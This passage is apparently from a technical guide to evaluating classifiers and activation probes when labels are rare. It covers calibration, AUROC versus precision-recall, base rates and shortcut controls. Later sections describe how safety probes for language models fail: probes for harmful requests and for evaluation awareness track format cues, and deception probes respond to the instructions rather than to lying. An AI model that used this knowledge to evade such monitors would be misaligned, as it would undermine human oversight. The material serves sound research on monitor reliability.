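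The recalibration step can overstate resolution when a model outputs many different values. If every output is unique, each group holds one example and its observed frequency is that example's label, so even random scores would appear to have perfect resolution. Wide bins avoid this, as does isotonic regression, which fits the best set of probabilities that never decrease as the score rises.

Recalibration can't add discrimination. That requires a different score, as *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points out. Recalibration can, however, destroy discrimination, as Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, found on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 equally common classes. Each class therefore has a base rate of 1%. Resin averaged the Brier score over the classes and over seven networks:

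| Recalibration | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00039 | 0.00702 | 0.00327 | 77.5% |
| Histogram binning | 0.00003 | 0.00128 | 0.00865 | 48.3% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression | 0.00033 | 0.00703 | 0.00320 | 77.3% |

Histogram binning replaces every output in a bin with the bin's frequency of positives. This version moved the networks most of the way to the constant predictor, whose Brier score here is 0.0099. An earlier study had judged this version the best method, using calibration error alone.

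Wide bins could explain the low resolution. If 1% of examples are positive and ten bins hold equal numbers of examples, even a perfect ranking puts nine negatives in the top bin for every positive. Resolution can then be at most 0.0009, or 0.0014 with fifteen bins. The measured value was 0.00128.

### An order of checks

A decomposition still gives one average over all examples. The checks below show where a model succeeds or fails. They should all use held-out data with the natural base rate. The middle column shows the results for a model that always outputs 0.01 when π = 0.01.

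| Check | Constant predictor | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each class | 4.61 on positives, 0.010 on negatives | Raising every output improves the loss on positives |
| Histogram of scores for each class | The same single spike for both | A few high-scoring negatives |
| Confusion matrix at the intended threshold | Recall 0, precision undefined | A good ranking with a badly placed threshold |
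| AUROC | 0.5 | Errors among the highest scores |
| Average precision | 0.01, the base rate | Positives far down the ranking |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 0.01, if ties break at random | Everything below that threshold |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | The number of false alarms per positive |
| Matthews correlation | 0, by convention | Whether misses or false alarms are the problem |

Computing the loss separately on each class takes one extra line of code. Let L₁ be the unweighted loss on positives and L₀ the unweighted loss on negatives. For a constant output p, e^(−L₁) equals p and e^(−L₀) equals 1 − p, so the two add up to 1. If they add up to more than 1, the average output must be higher on positives than on negatives, because each term is a geometric mean, which never exceeds the ordinary mean. Finley's recalibrated forecasts have losses of 2.85 and 0.017, which give 0.058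 + 0.983 = 1.04. A sum of 1 or less is inconclusive, because poor calibration can lower the sum even if the model separates the classes.

Histograms of the predicted probabilities for each class show separation more directly than the spread of all outputs does. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) call four items essential: a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome, AUROC, a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness. When the label is rare, the positives are visible only if each class's histogram is scaled to its own total. A logarithmic vertical axis also helps, because it shows small groups of high-scoring negatives. With 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, the top 1% of negatives contains about as many cases as the whole positive class, but they hardly show on a linear axis.

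The confusion matrix counts hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections at one threshold, which should be chosen according to how harmful each type of error is. A constant predictor flags nothing if its output is below the threshold and everything if it is above. When it flags everything, its recall is 1 and its precision equals the base rate π.

People often summarise the confusion matrix with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. At a base rate of 0.01, flagging everything gives an F1 of about 0.02, and so does flagging a random half. Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 measures on whether the correct probabilities get the best expected value, and on whether the measure has a clear focus, meaning that it is either purely statistical or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure to fail both criteria.

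When the relative harm of misses and false alarms is known, net benefit is a better summary. It equals (TP − FP × t/(1 − t))/N, where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of examples, and t is the probability threshold that the relative harm implies. Flagging nothing scores 0. At t = 0.5, a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and Finley's forecasts score (28 − 72)/2,803. This is worse than never forecasting a tornado, which was Gilbert's objection. At t = 0.1, a miss is nine times as bad, and the forecasts score (28 − 8)/2,803, which is better than never forecasting one. Finley's forecasts are better than both always and never forecasting a tornado for anyone who thinks a miss is between about 2.6 and 117 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that range, it would be better to forecast a tornado every time.

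AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the examples, not on a threshold. It counts ties as half, so a constant predictor scores 0.5, which makes AUROC the quickest single test for one. Average precision also depends on the ranking, and is the mean of the precision at each positive's score. Its chance level is the base rate, so it can't be interpreted without that rate. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) describes a common benchmark in which one class of photographs counts as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Because 90% of the test images are positive, random predictions get an average precision of 0.90.

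Recall at a fixed low false positive rate measures the part of the ranking that a detector with few false alarms would use. The highest-scoring negatives set the threshold, so the test set needs many negatives. With only 300, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on just three examples.

Balanced accuracy is macro-averaged recall, so a constant answer scores 1/K with K classes. With two classes it equals (1 + recall − false positive rate)/2, which is Peirce's 1884 score on a different scale, and Finley's forecasts score 0.76. Van Calster and colleagues point out that choosing a threshold to maximise recall minus the false positive rate implies a threshold equal to the base rate. At π = 0.01, balanced accuracy therefore gives one miss the same weight as 99 false alarms. At that base rate, a model with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 has a balanced accuracy of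 0.9, though 11 of every 12 inputs it flags are negative.

The Matthews correlation is the correlation between predicted and true labels. With TP, TN, FP and FN for true and false positives and negatives, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are good. Finley's tornado forecasts score 0.38. For a model that flags nothing, the formula gives 0/0, which software usually reports as 0. Some papers rescale the measure. Hermary and colleagues put it on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance level is 0.5. A reader who mistook that 0.5 for an ordinary Matthews correlation would think a detector no better than chance was fairly good.

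### Three diagnoses that a model never made

A result from dermatology shows why the average recall over classes should be reported with the recall for each class. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) trained small classifiers on the frozen features of an image model to sort skin lesions into eight diagnoses. About half of the images show ordinary moles. To imitate diagnostic mistakes, they changed 40% of the training labels to similar-looking conditions. One training method, Co-Teaching, uses two networks that select low-loss examples for each other, on the assumption that a low loss indicates a correct label.

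| Diagnosis | Recall, Co-Teaching | Recall, weighted cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mole | 82.5% | 67.4% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 83.9% | 48.6% |
| Melanoma | 56.6% | 44.2% |
| Benign keratosis | 44.7% | 39.4% |
| Actinic keratosis | 13.2% | 54.9% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 0% | 52.6% |
| Dermatofibroma | 0% | 50.0% |
| Vascular lesion | 0% | 71.6% |

Co-Teaching had an accuracy of 68.1%, but always answering "mole" would score about 51%. Its balanced accuracy was 35.1%, compared with 12.5% for a constant answer and 53.6% for weighted cross-entropy. The low balanced accuracy reveals a problem, but a model with 35.1% recall on every diagnosis would have the same balanced accuracy. Only the recall for each diagnosis shows that the model never found squamous cell carcinoma, which is malignant.

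Rarity alone did not cause this failure. Co-Teaching's balanced accuracy was 50.5% when the same share of labels was changed at random, and 94.1% on a more balanced set of blood cells with look-alike label errors. Li and Wang explain that common classes dominate the low-loss examples, while changed labels raise the loss on certain rare classes. Because Co-Teaching took a low loss as evidence of a correct label, it removed those rare classes from training.

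### The dispute over ROC and precision-recall curves

An ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and AUPRC is the area under it. Average precision approximates AUPRC. Many researchers believe AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare.

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) supports the claim in its title with simulated classifiers. At one threshold, a classifier found 500 of 1,000 positives and wrongly flagged 16% of negatives. With 1,000 negatives, that is 160 false alarms and a precision of 76%, but with 10,000 negatives it is 1,600 false alarms and a precision of 24%. Both cases are the same point on the ROC curve, so a reader could easily miss how much worse the second is in practice. Saito and Rehmsmeier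 also built two classifiers with the same AUROC, 0.8. The one that performed much better among the highest scores had the higher AUPRC.

One test compared programs that search a worm's genome for microRNA genes, using 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106. Both AUPRCs were well above the 0.008 expected by chance. MiRFinder could find about a quarter of the genes while a quarter of the candidates it flagged were real. That would suit a biologist who can test only a few candidates, but choosing by AUROC alone would have led to RNAmicro.

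Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, argue that the ROC curve is not misleading when classes are imbalanced. They drew scores for positives and negatives from fixed distributions and varied only the ratio of the classes, from 1:1 to 1:99. AUROC stayed the same, but AUPRC changed drastically even though the classifier separated the classes equally well. In their view, people think AUROC is inflated because they treat AUPRC as the truth. Subtracting the chance level from AUPRC, or dividing by it, did not make the values comparable across base rates, because the effect of imbalance depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

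When two classifiers differ among the highest scores, Richardson and colleagues recommend comparing them by partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to a limit such as 0.1. This measure distinguished the two simulated classifiers and did not depend on the base rate. Richardson and colleagues also compared two predictors of which parts of an antibody bind to its target. The first had an AUROC of 0.89 and an AUPRC of 0.74, and the second had 0.87 and 0.65. The predictors' partial AUROCs differed by 0.07. The full AUROC made the difference look small because it averages over the whole ranking, and class imbalance did not cause the gap.

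Adding negatives can raise AUROC if the new negatives are easier than the old ones, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.8 on 1,000 difficult negatives, and someone adds 9,000 that score below every positive. The AUROC rises to 0.98, while average precision does not change. Testing a hallucination probe only on entities, as Obeso and colleagues did, avoids this inflation.

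McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, express the two areas in matching form. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive, FPR(t) the share of negatives that score above t, and F(t) the share of all inputs that do. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(t)/F(t)

Dividing by F(t) gives the most weight to false positives at the top of the ranking, where few inputs score higher. For example, in a test set with one positive and 99 negatives, average precision is 1 divided by the positive's rank. Moving the positive from second place to first raises average precision by 0.5, but moving it from 51st to 50th raises it by only 0.0004. Either move raises AUROC by about 0.01.

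McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on how people will use the scores, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are a serious problem and only the top candidates matter, as in choosing molecules for laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how the model will be used, and when misses are a serious problem, because the threshold will then be low.

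They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups with a higher base rate, whose members fill the top of the ranking. In a simulation with base rates of 5% in one group and 1% in another, they repeatedly made small random changes to the ranking and kept the best according to one of the two measures. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups. Selecting by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. The effect was mild on four real data sets, and clearer where the groups' base rates differed more.

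The belief that imbalance calls for AUPRC is widespread and often poorly supported. McDermott and colleagues found it in 424 papers. Of these, 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The belief still appears in *VAE-Inf* (2026), which cites Saito and Rehmsmeier in support of it.

The critics are right that a low base rate doesn't inflate AUROC, and AUROC is better for testing whether scores separate the classes at all, or for comparing data sets with different base rates. But Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that someone who has to act on the flagged cases needs to know the precision, and the model with the highest AUROC may be a poor choice for that person. Many detectors of rare events are used this way because people can review only a small share of the inputs, so it is worth measuring performance at the top of the ranking separately.

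Partial AUROC can measure how well the scores separate the classes below a chosen false positive rate, but Van Calster and colleagues object that no fixed limit on that rate makes sense without considering the base rate and the recall. The objection also applies to recall at a fixed false positive rate. Working out the limit from the precision that users need is a practical way to address it.

### How precision changes with the base rate

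With recall r and false positive rate f, precision is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Here is the same detector, with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.01, applied to 100,000 inputs at three base rates:

| Base rate π | Positives found | False alarms | Precision | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 0.65 |
| 0.001 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 0.27 |

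The detector's balanced accuracy is 0.945 in every row. Its precision falls because it finds fewer positives, down from 45,000 to 90, while false alarms rise from 500 to 999. The ratio of correct flags to false alarms is (r/f) × π/(1 − π). The factor r/f is a property of the detector and stays at 90, so the ratio falls only because π, the share of positives in the population, falls.

The formula can convert published results to a different base rate. The hallucination probe of Obeso and colleagues had a recall of 65% at a false positive rate of 10%, so r/f is 6.5. If one entity in 20 were hallucinated, the odds would be 6.5/19, and about a quarter of the flagged entities would be hallucinated. Many probe studies test on equal numbers of positives and negatives, so their precision doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic, though their recall and false positive rate can.

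A required precision sets a maximum false positive rate, f. For at least half of all flags to be correct, f can be at most rπ/(1 − π), where r is recall and π is the base rate. At a base rate of 0.001 and a recall of 0.9, that limit is about 0.0009, so recall at a 1% false positive rate would be measured at a threshold too low to meet the requirement.

Average precision has no such simple conversion, but it can be recomputed from the scores by giving each negative a larger weight. On a balanced test set, a weight of 999 reproduces a base rate of 0.001. Each negative then counts as 999, so a small error in the measured false positive rate can greatly change the precision. If a detector flags none of 1,000 test negatives, its observed precision is 100%, but a detector with an actual false positive rate of 0.3% would also flag none about one time in 20. At a base rate of 0.001 and a recall of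 0.9, that rate means a precision of 23%. Testing on more negatives reduces this uncertainty, and they are usually easy to collect.

Like the logit correction for a new base rate, these conversions assume that each class looks the same in the new setting. If the new negatives are harder to tell from positives, f will rise.

### How much a few positives can show

Recall is calculated only from the positives, so the estimate is uncertain when there are few of them, even if the test set is large. The earlier narrative probe found 6 of 8 causality tokens, a recall of 75%, with an exact 95% interval from about 35% to 97%. If the true recall were 35%, the chance of finding six or more of the eight would be 2.5%, as would the chance of finding six or fewer if it were 97%. The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 45% to 105%, so it is unsuitable for counts this small.

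| Positives found | Recall | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0% | 0% to 37% |
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 35% to 97% |
| 60 of 80 | 75% | 64% to 84% |

The first row matters when a model is suspected of being a constant predictor. A model that finds none of eight positives may still have a true recall of one in three, so its scores are better evidence of whether it separates the classes than its decisions are.

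Precision is also uncertain when a model flags few inputs. If 6 of 12 flags are correct, the 95% confidence interval is 21% to 79%. Such intervals assume that the examples are independent. Tokens from the same document or images of the same patient are correlated, so the real uncertainty is larger. Resampling whole documents or patients, and recomputing the measure each time, gives an interval that accounts for this correlation.

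AUROC uses every score, but it too is noisy when positives are few. When negatives are plentiful, the AUROC of random scores has a standard deviation of about 1/√(12n₁), where n₁ is the number of positives. That is 0.10 for 8 positives and 0.03 for 100. With 8 positives, an AUROC of 0.65 is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the 0.5 expected from random scores, which is weak evidence that the model separates the classes.

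Hermary and colleagues saw this noise when they scored random predictions 100 times at each of many class ratios. At the most extreme ratios, the runs that scored above 0.5 had an average AUROC of about 0.75, so a useless model could easily appear to be that good. The number of positives is a more likely cause than class imbalance, which is their explanation. With a single positive, a random AUROC is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of those above 0.5 is exactly 0.75.

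Comparisons between models need even more positives. Suppose one probe finds 5 of 8 positives and another finds all 8. If the probes were equally good, each positive that only one of them found would be equally likely to have been found by either, so the same probe would find all three a quarter of the time. That chance falls below 5% only when the probes disagree on at least six positives.

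## Testing what the separation rests on

A model whose scores separate the classes must be using its input, but it may be using very little of it. If positives are more common with some words, hospitals or prompt templates than with others, a model can learn which group an example belongs to and output that group's base rate for every example in it.

### A word lookup with an AUROC of 0.99

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, 100 of which express a cause, and a probe has to mark those 100. They are all instances of just three words, each of which also has other uses.

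| Word | Tokens | Positives | Lookup score |
|---|---|---|---|
| because | 40 | 36 | 0.9 |
| since | 60 | 24 | 0.4 |
| for | 400 | 40 | 0.1 |
| All others | 9,500 | 0 | 0 |

A rule can score each token by the share of that word's uses that are positive, ignoring the rest of the sentence. This rule has an AUROC of 0.99 and a loss of 0.018 against a baseline of 0.056, for a normalised score of 0.67. Its average precision is 0.55, compared with 0.01 by chance. But it gives all 400 uses of "for" the same score, so its AUROC among them is 0.5. The overall AUROC is high because 96% of the negatives are words that never carry the label.

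The lookup's loss can serve as a second baseline. If group g holds a share s_g of the examples and has a base rate π_g, the lowest loss for a model that knows only the group is

Σ s_g H(π_g)

A model that also uses context should get below this. The shares should come from the training split. A word seen once has a share of exactly 0 or 1, so the shares of infrequent words should be pulled towards the overall base rate.

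### One base rate per hospital

The pneumonia detector that learned to recognise hospitals is a real case of the same shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking patients by their hospital's base rate alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. In the full data, about 73% of the pairs that AUROC compares consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and the hospital is enough to rank those correctly.

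A network trained on data from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled data, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. At a third hospital system it scored 0.815, with a wide confidence interval because that system had only 39 positives. The network had therefore learned something about lungs, but much less than one would infer from the pooled score.

Zech and colleagues also built training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, but the split between the two hospitals varied. Making pneumonia much more common at one hospital raised the AUROC on pooled data but not on data from the third hospital system. A network correctly identified the hospital for over 99.9% of X-rays from both hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports near-perfect results for a similar test on four public data sets.

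### Shuffled labels and random inputs

Several controls can reveal such a shortcut. Each needs the constant predictor's score on the same data beside it.

| Control | Result that counts against the model or its evaluation | Constant predictor's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the training labels | Held-out AUROC stays well above chance | AUROC 0.5, balanced accuracy 1/K |
| Shuffle them within each group | AUROC is as high as with the real labels | AUROC 0.5 |
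| Replace the inputs with random ones | The score is close to that on real inputs | Accuracy of always choosing the commonest class |
| Train on surface features only | The simple classifier matches the model | Baseline loss H(π), average precision π |
| Keep each group in one split | The score falls to chance on new groups | The same figures at the new groups' base rate |
| Hold the cue fixed | AUROC falls to 0.5, or the flags follow the cue | The same figures at the base rate of that subset |

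The shuffled-label control retrains the classifier on permuted training labels, with the same number of positives, class weights, stopping rule and method of choosing a layer. The classifier is then scored against the true held-out labels. An AUROC well above 0.5 usually means there is a mistake in the evaluation, such as choosing the layer on the test set.

Yu, Kong and colleagues ran this control in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), using probes for five factors in judgments of blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally. For intention and obligation, balanced accuracy approached 90% in the larger models, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%. Scores are noisy when positives are few, so it is better to shuffle many times. If the real model scores higher than all 99 models trained on shuffled labels, the p-value is 0.01.

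Shuffling labels across all words cannot detect a model that only looks up how often each word is positive, because it also breaks the link between words and labels. The lookup's AUROC would drop from 0.99 to about 0.5, as a good model's would. Shuffling labels within each word preserves that link. The word "for" still has 40 positives, but they fall on random uses of it. The lookup still gets 0.99 on these shuffled labels, so a model has learned from context only to the extent that it does better on the real ones.

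The random-input control replaces each activation vector with random numbers of the same variance and keeps the labels. The control that scored 47% in the comparison with the BERT narrative probe drew a new vector for every token, which removed even the word's identity. A stricter version gives each word one fixed random vector, so a probe can learn each word's usual label but nothing from context. Another version uses activations from an untrained network.

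### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can memorise words. They trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in proportion to the real tag frequencies, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. Context doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

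| Probe and activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

Adding 1,000 hidden units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 on the control task, so the small gain may come from memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout did not reliably help. ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than its first but more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage may come from making words easier to identify. The untrained network came within a point of ELMo on the real task, so much of this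 task can be done without anything learned from context.

Unlike shuffling labels, the original control task design assigns one random label to each distinct word, so every occurrence of a word has the same label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes, but describes them only as random labels for inputs. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) keeps the original design.

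When the label is rare, selectivity needs to be computed from AUROC or balanced accuracy instead of accuracy. At a base rate of 0.01, a constant predictor is 99% accurate on both the real task and the control task. A perfect probe therefore has a selectivity of only one percentage point if the probe trained on the control task learns only the base rate. The control task's random labels also need checking, because if a word that makes up 5% of the tokens is labeled positive, the control task's base rate will be at least 5%.

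Later papers criticised the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a single label removes the ambiguity of real language and may leave a fairly trivial task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control task accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model. Control task accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and low selectivity may just mean that the activations identify words well.

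*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the code needed to transmit the labels, and reports that this measure needs less tuning of the probe. One way to compute the length is to train the probe on a growing part of the data and add up its losses on the part that comes next each time. A probe that has to memorise improves slowly, so its total is large. The constant predictor's total is the number of examples times H(π), or 560 nats for 10,000 examples at a base rate of 0.01.

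Selectivity measures what a probe could memorise, but it doesn't prove that the probe relied on memorised words in the real task. Comparing the probe with a classifier that has only the words tests this more directly.

### Surface-feature baselines

The procedure is to train a simple classifier on the suspected cue alone, with the same labels and splits. The features might be the word itself, the template, the source, or a bag of words, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order.

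Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular collection of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles. A classifier that saw only the subject field had an F1 of 1.000, because real and fake articles never shared a subject. Flagging every article as fake would score 0.69. Removing the subject field, the name of the news agency that supplied the real articles, and duplicate articles lowered a text classifier's F1 only slightly, from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights still left an F1 of 0.926. The remaining cue was a general difference in editorial style, which deleting specific words would not remove.

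In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that detect harmful requests to language models. The probes were over 98% accurate on data like their training data. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Since these counts are usually enough to score well on the test set, the probes' accuracy on it doesn't show whether they rely on the same words.

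Bei and colleagues leave to future work a comparison between their narrative probe and a baseline classifier that uses only parts of speech. In their data, 79% of character tokens were pronouns or proper nouns, partly because their annotation rules defined the categories that way. Much of the probe's 94% accuracy could therefore come from detecting parts of speech.

### Keeping each group on one side of the split

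In a grouped split, all examples that share a word, template or source go into the same part of the data. A lookup has no entry for a new word, so it predicts the overall base rate for every new word, and its AUROC on those words is 0.5.

The validation set also needs its own groups. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) studied classifiers that decide whether one word names a type of another, as "cat" does for "animal". When the validation set shared words with the training set, tuning favoured settings that led the classifier to memorise words, and those settings did worse on new words.

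Grouped splits can also waste data. If each example is a pair of words, any pair with one word on each side of the split must be discarded. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) notes that an earlier split had discarded about half the pairs and left a small training set. With a split that discarded only about 30%, the scores of supervised methods did not fall dramatically. A lower score after regrouping may therefore come from having less training data, and a random split of the same size would show whether it does. *HyperLex* (2016) relays the argument that a random split can be closer to real use, where a model has often seen one of the words before. For a detector, the split should hold out the kinds of things that will be new in deployment.

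With rare labels, the number of groups that contain positives may matter more than the number of positives. The 100 positives in the example text come from only three words. Holding one out tests the model on a single word, and the result may not hold for others. A grouped test on the narrative probe's causality tokens would be almost as weak, because they include only seven words.

The held-out groups may also have a different base rate. When Verma trained on some subjects and tested on others, F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807. Resampling the test articles to restore the original class proportions raised F1 to 0.943, so most of the fall came from the base rate and the threshold. Average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, which Verma counts as a real loss of discrimination. But fake articles were rarer in the new test set, which by itself lowers average precision, so AUROC would be a cleaner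 comparison.

DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did better than the linear classifier on familiar subjects, but its average precision fell by 12.9 points on new ones, compared with 5.2 points for the linear classifier. On LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims, every model had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57, and none did better than always choosing the more common class.

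### Holding the cue fixed

The simplest version of this test is to score the model only on existing examples that share the cue, such as the 400 uses of "for". The base rate among them is 0.1, so the constant predictor's loss is 0.325 and its average precision is 0.1. A model that uses context should have an AUROC above 0.5.

Sometimes the cue and the label never come apart in the existing data, so researchers have to write new examples. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes meant to detect whether a language model is being tested or used normally. Earlier probes had learned from benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which also differ in format. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, then tested it on ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions and on test material in conversational form. A second probe was trained on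 all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe flagged a prompt as a test:

| Prompt | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe looks almost perfect on the first and third rows alone. When all four rows are weighted equally, its recall is 49% and its false positive rate is 47%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.51, compared with 0.50 for a constant predictor. Ordinary requests rewritten in a formal tone, but without the benchmark layout, caused almost no false alarms, so the probe was responding to layout and not to tone.

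The second probe's balanced accuracy is 0.98, but it could have learned to recognise the source of the prompts, because all the conversational test prompts came from one data set and the split was random. A split by source would test this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) accepts the finding about format and adds controls for such artefacts.

Wang and colleagues kept the form of harmful requests but made the content harmless, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. Always answering "harmless" would have scored 100%, because this test set had only one class. Rewording the same requests raised the probes' accuracy to between 83% and 100%. When asked directly, the language models themselves classified harmful and harmless requests from the original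 data with at least 96.5% accuracy. The probes' training data contained no harmless requests in the form of harmful ones, so training did not penalise the probes for relying on form. An obvious first remedy would be to add some of these requests as negatives.

Single words can have a similar effect. The probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) classified a harmless message as high-stakes because it contained the word "emergency".

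Other probes partly hold up under such tests. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs further processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. Part of the data consisted of families of eight requests about the same scenario, one for each combination of answers, so the scenario gave no clue to the label. They kept each family within a single data split.

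Across four language models, the probes got all three answers right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the main test requests. Classifiers that used only the text did so for 83% to 86%, and always giving the same answer would do so for 12.5%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes fell to 58% to 62% and the text classifiers to 36% to 39%. The probes therefore use more than the cues those classifiers found, but misleading wording still affects them.

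A test can also hold the label fixed and vary the cue. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) did this with probes trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones, which researchers might hope to use as lie detectors. The responses contained no claim that could be true or false, so the model was never lying, but the probes still separated the two kinds of instruction. A high AUROC on instructions therefore does not show that a probe detects lies.

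### Whether the model uses the information

A probe that passes every control shows that the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information to produce its answers. Choo and colleagues say they did not test whether their models use it when choosing tools.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires changing the activations. Yu and colleagues shifted them along each probe's direction just before the model judged blame or responsibility, and checked whether the judgment changed as psychological theory predicts. The controls were no shift, a shift in a random direction, and a shift along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. At 60% of the way through the network, 33 of 50 combinations of model, task and factor passed. At the final layer only 9 passed, although the factors could still be decoded well there.

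If shifting the activations along the direction doesn't change the model's answer, the model may still use the information, because the shift may have been too small or in the wrong place. If the answer does change, this shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that it normally does. This evidence is necessary for a claim about how the model reasons, but not for a detector, which works as long as the activations keep the same relationship to the label in deployment.
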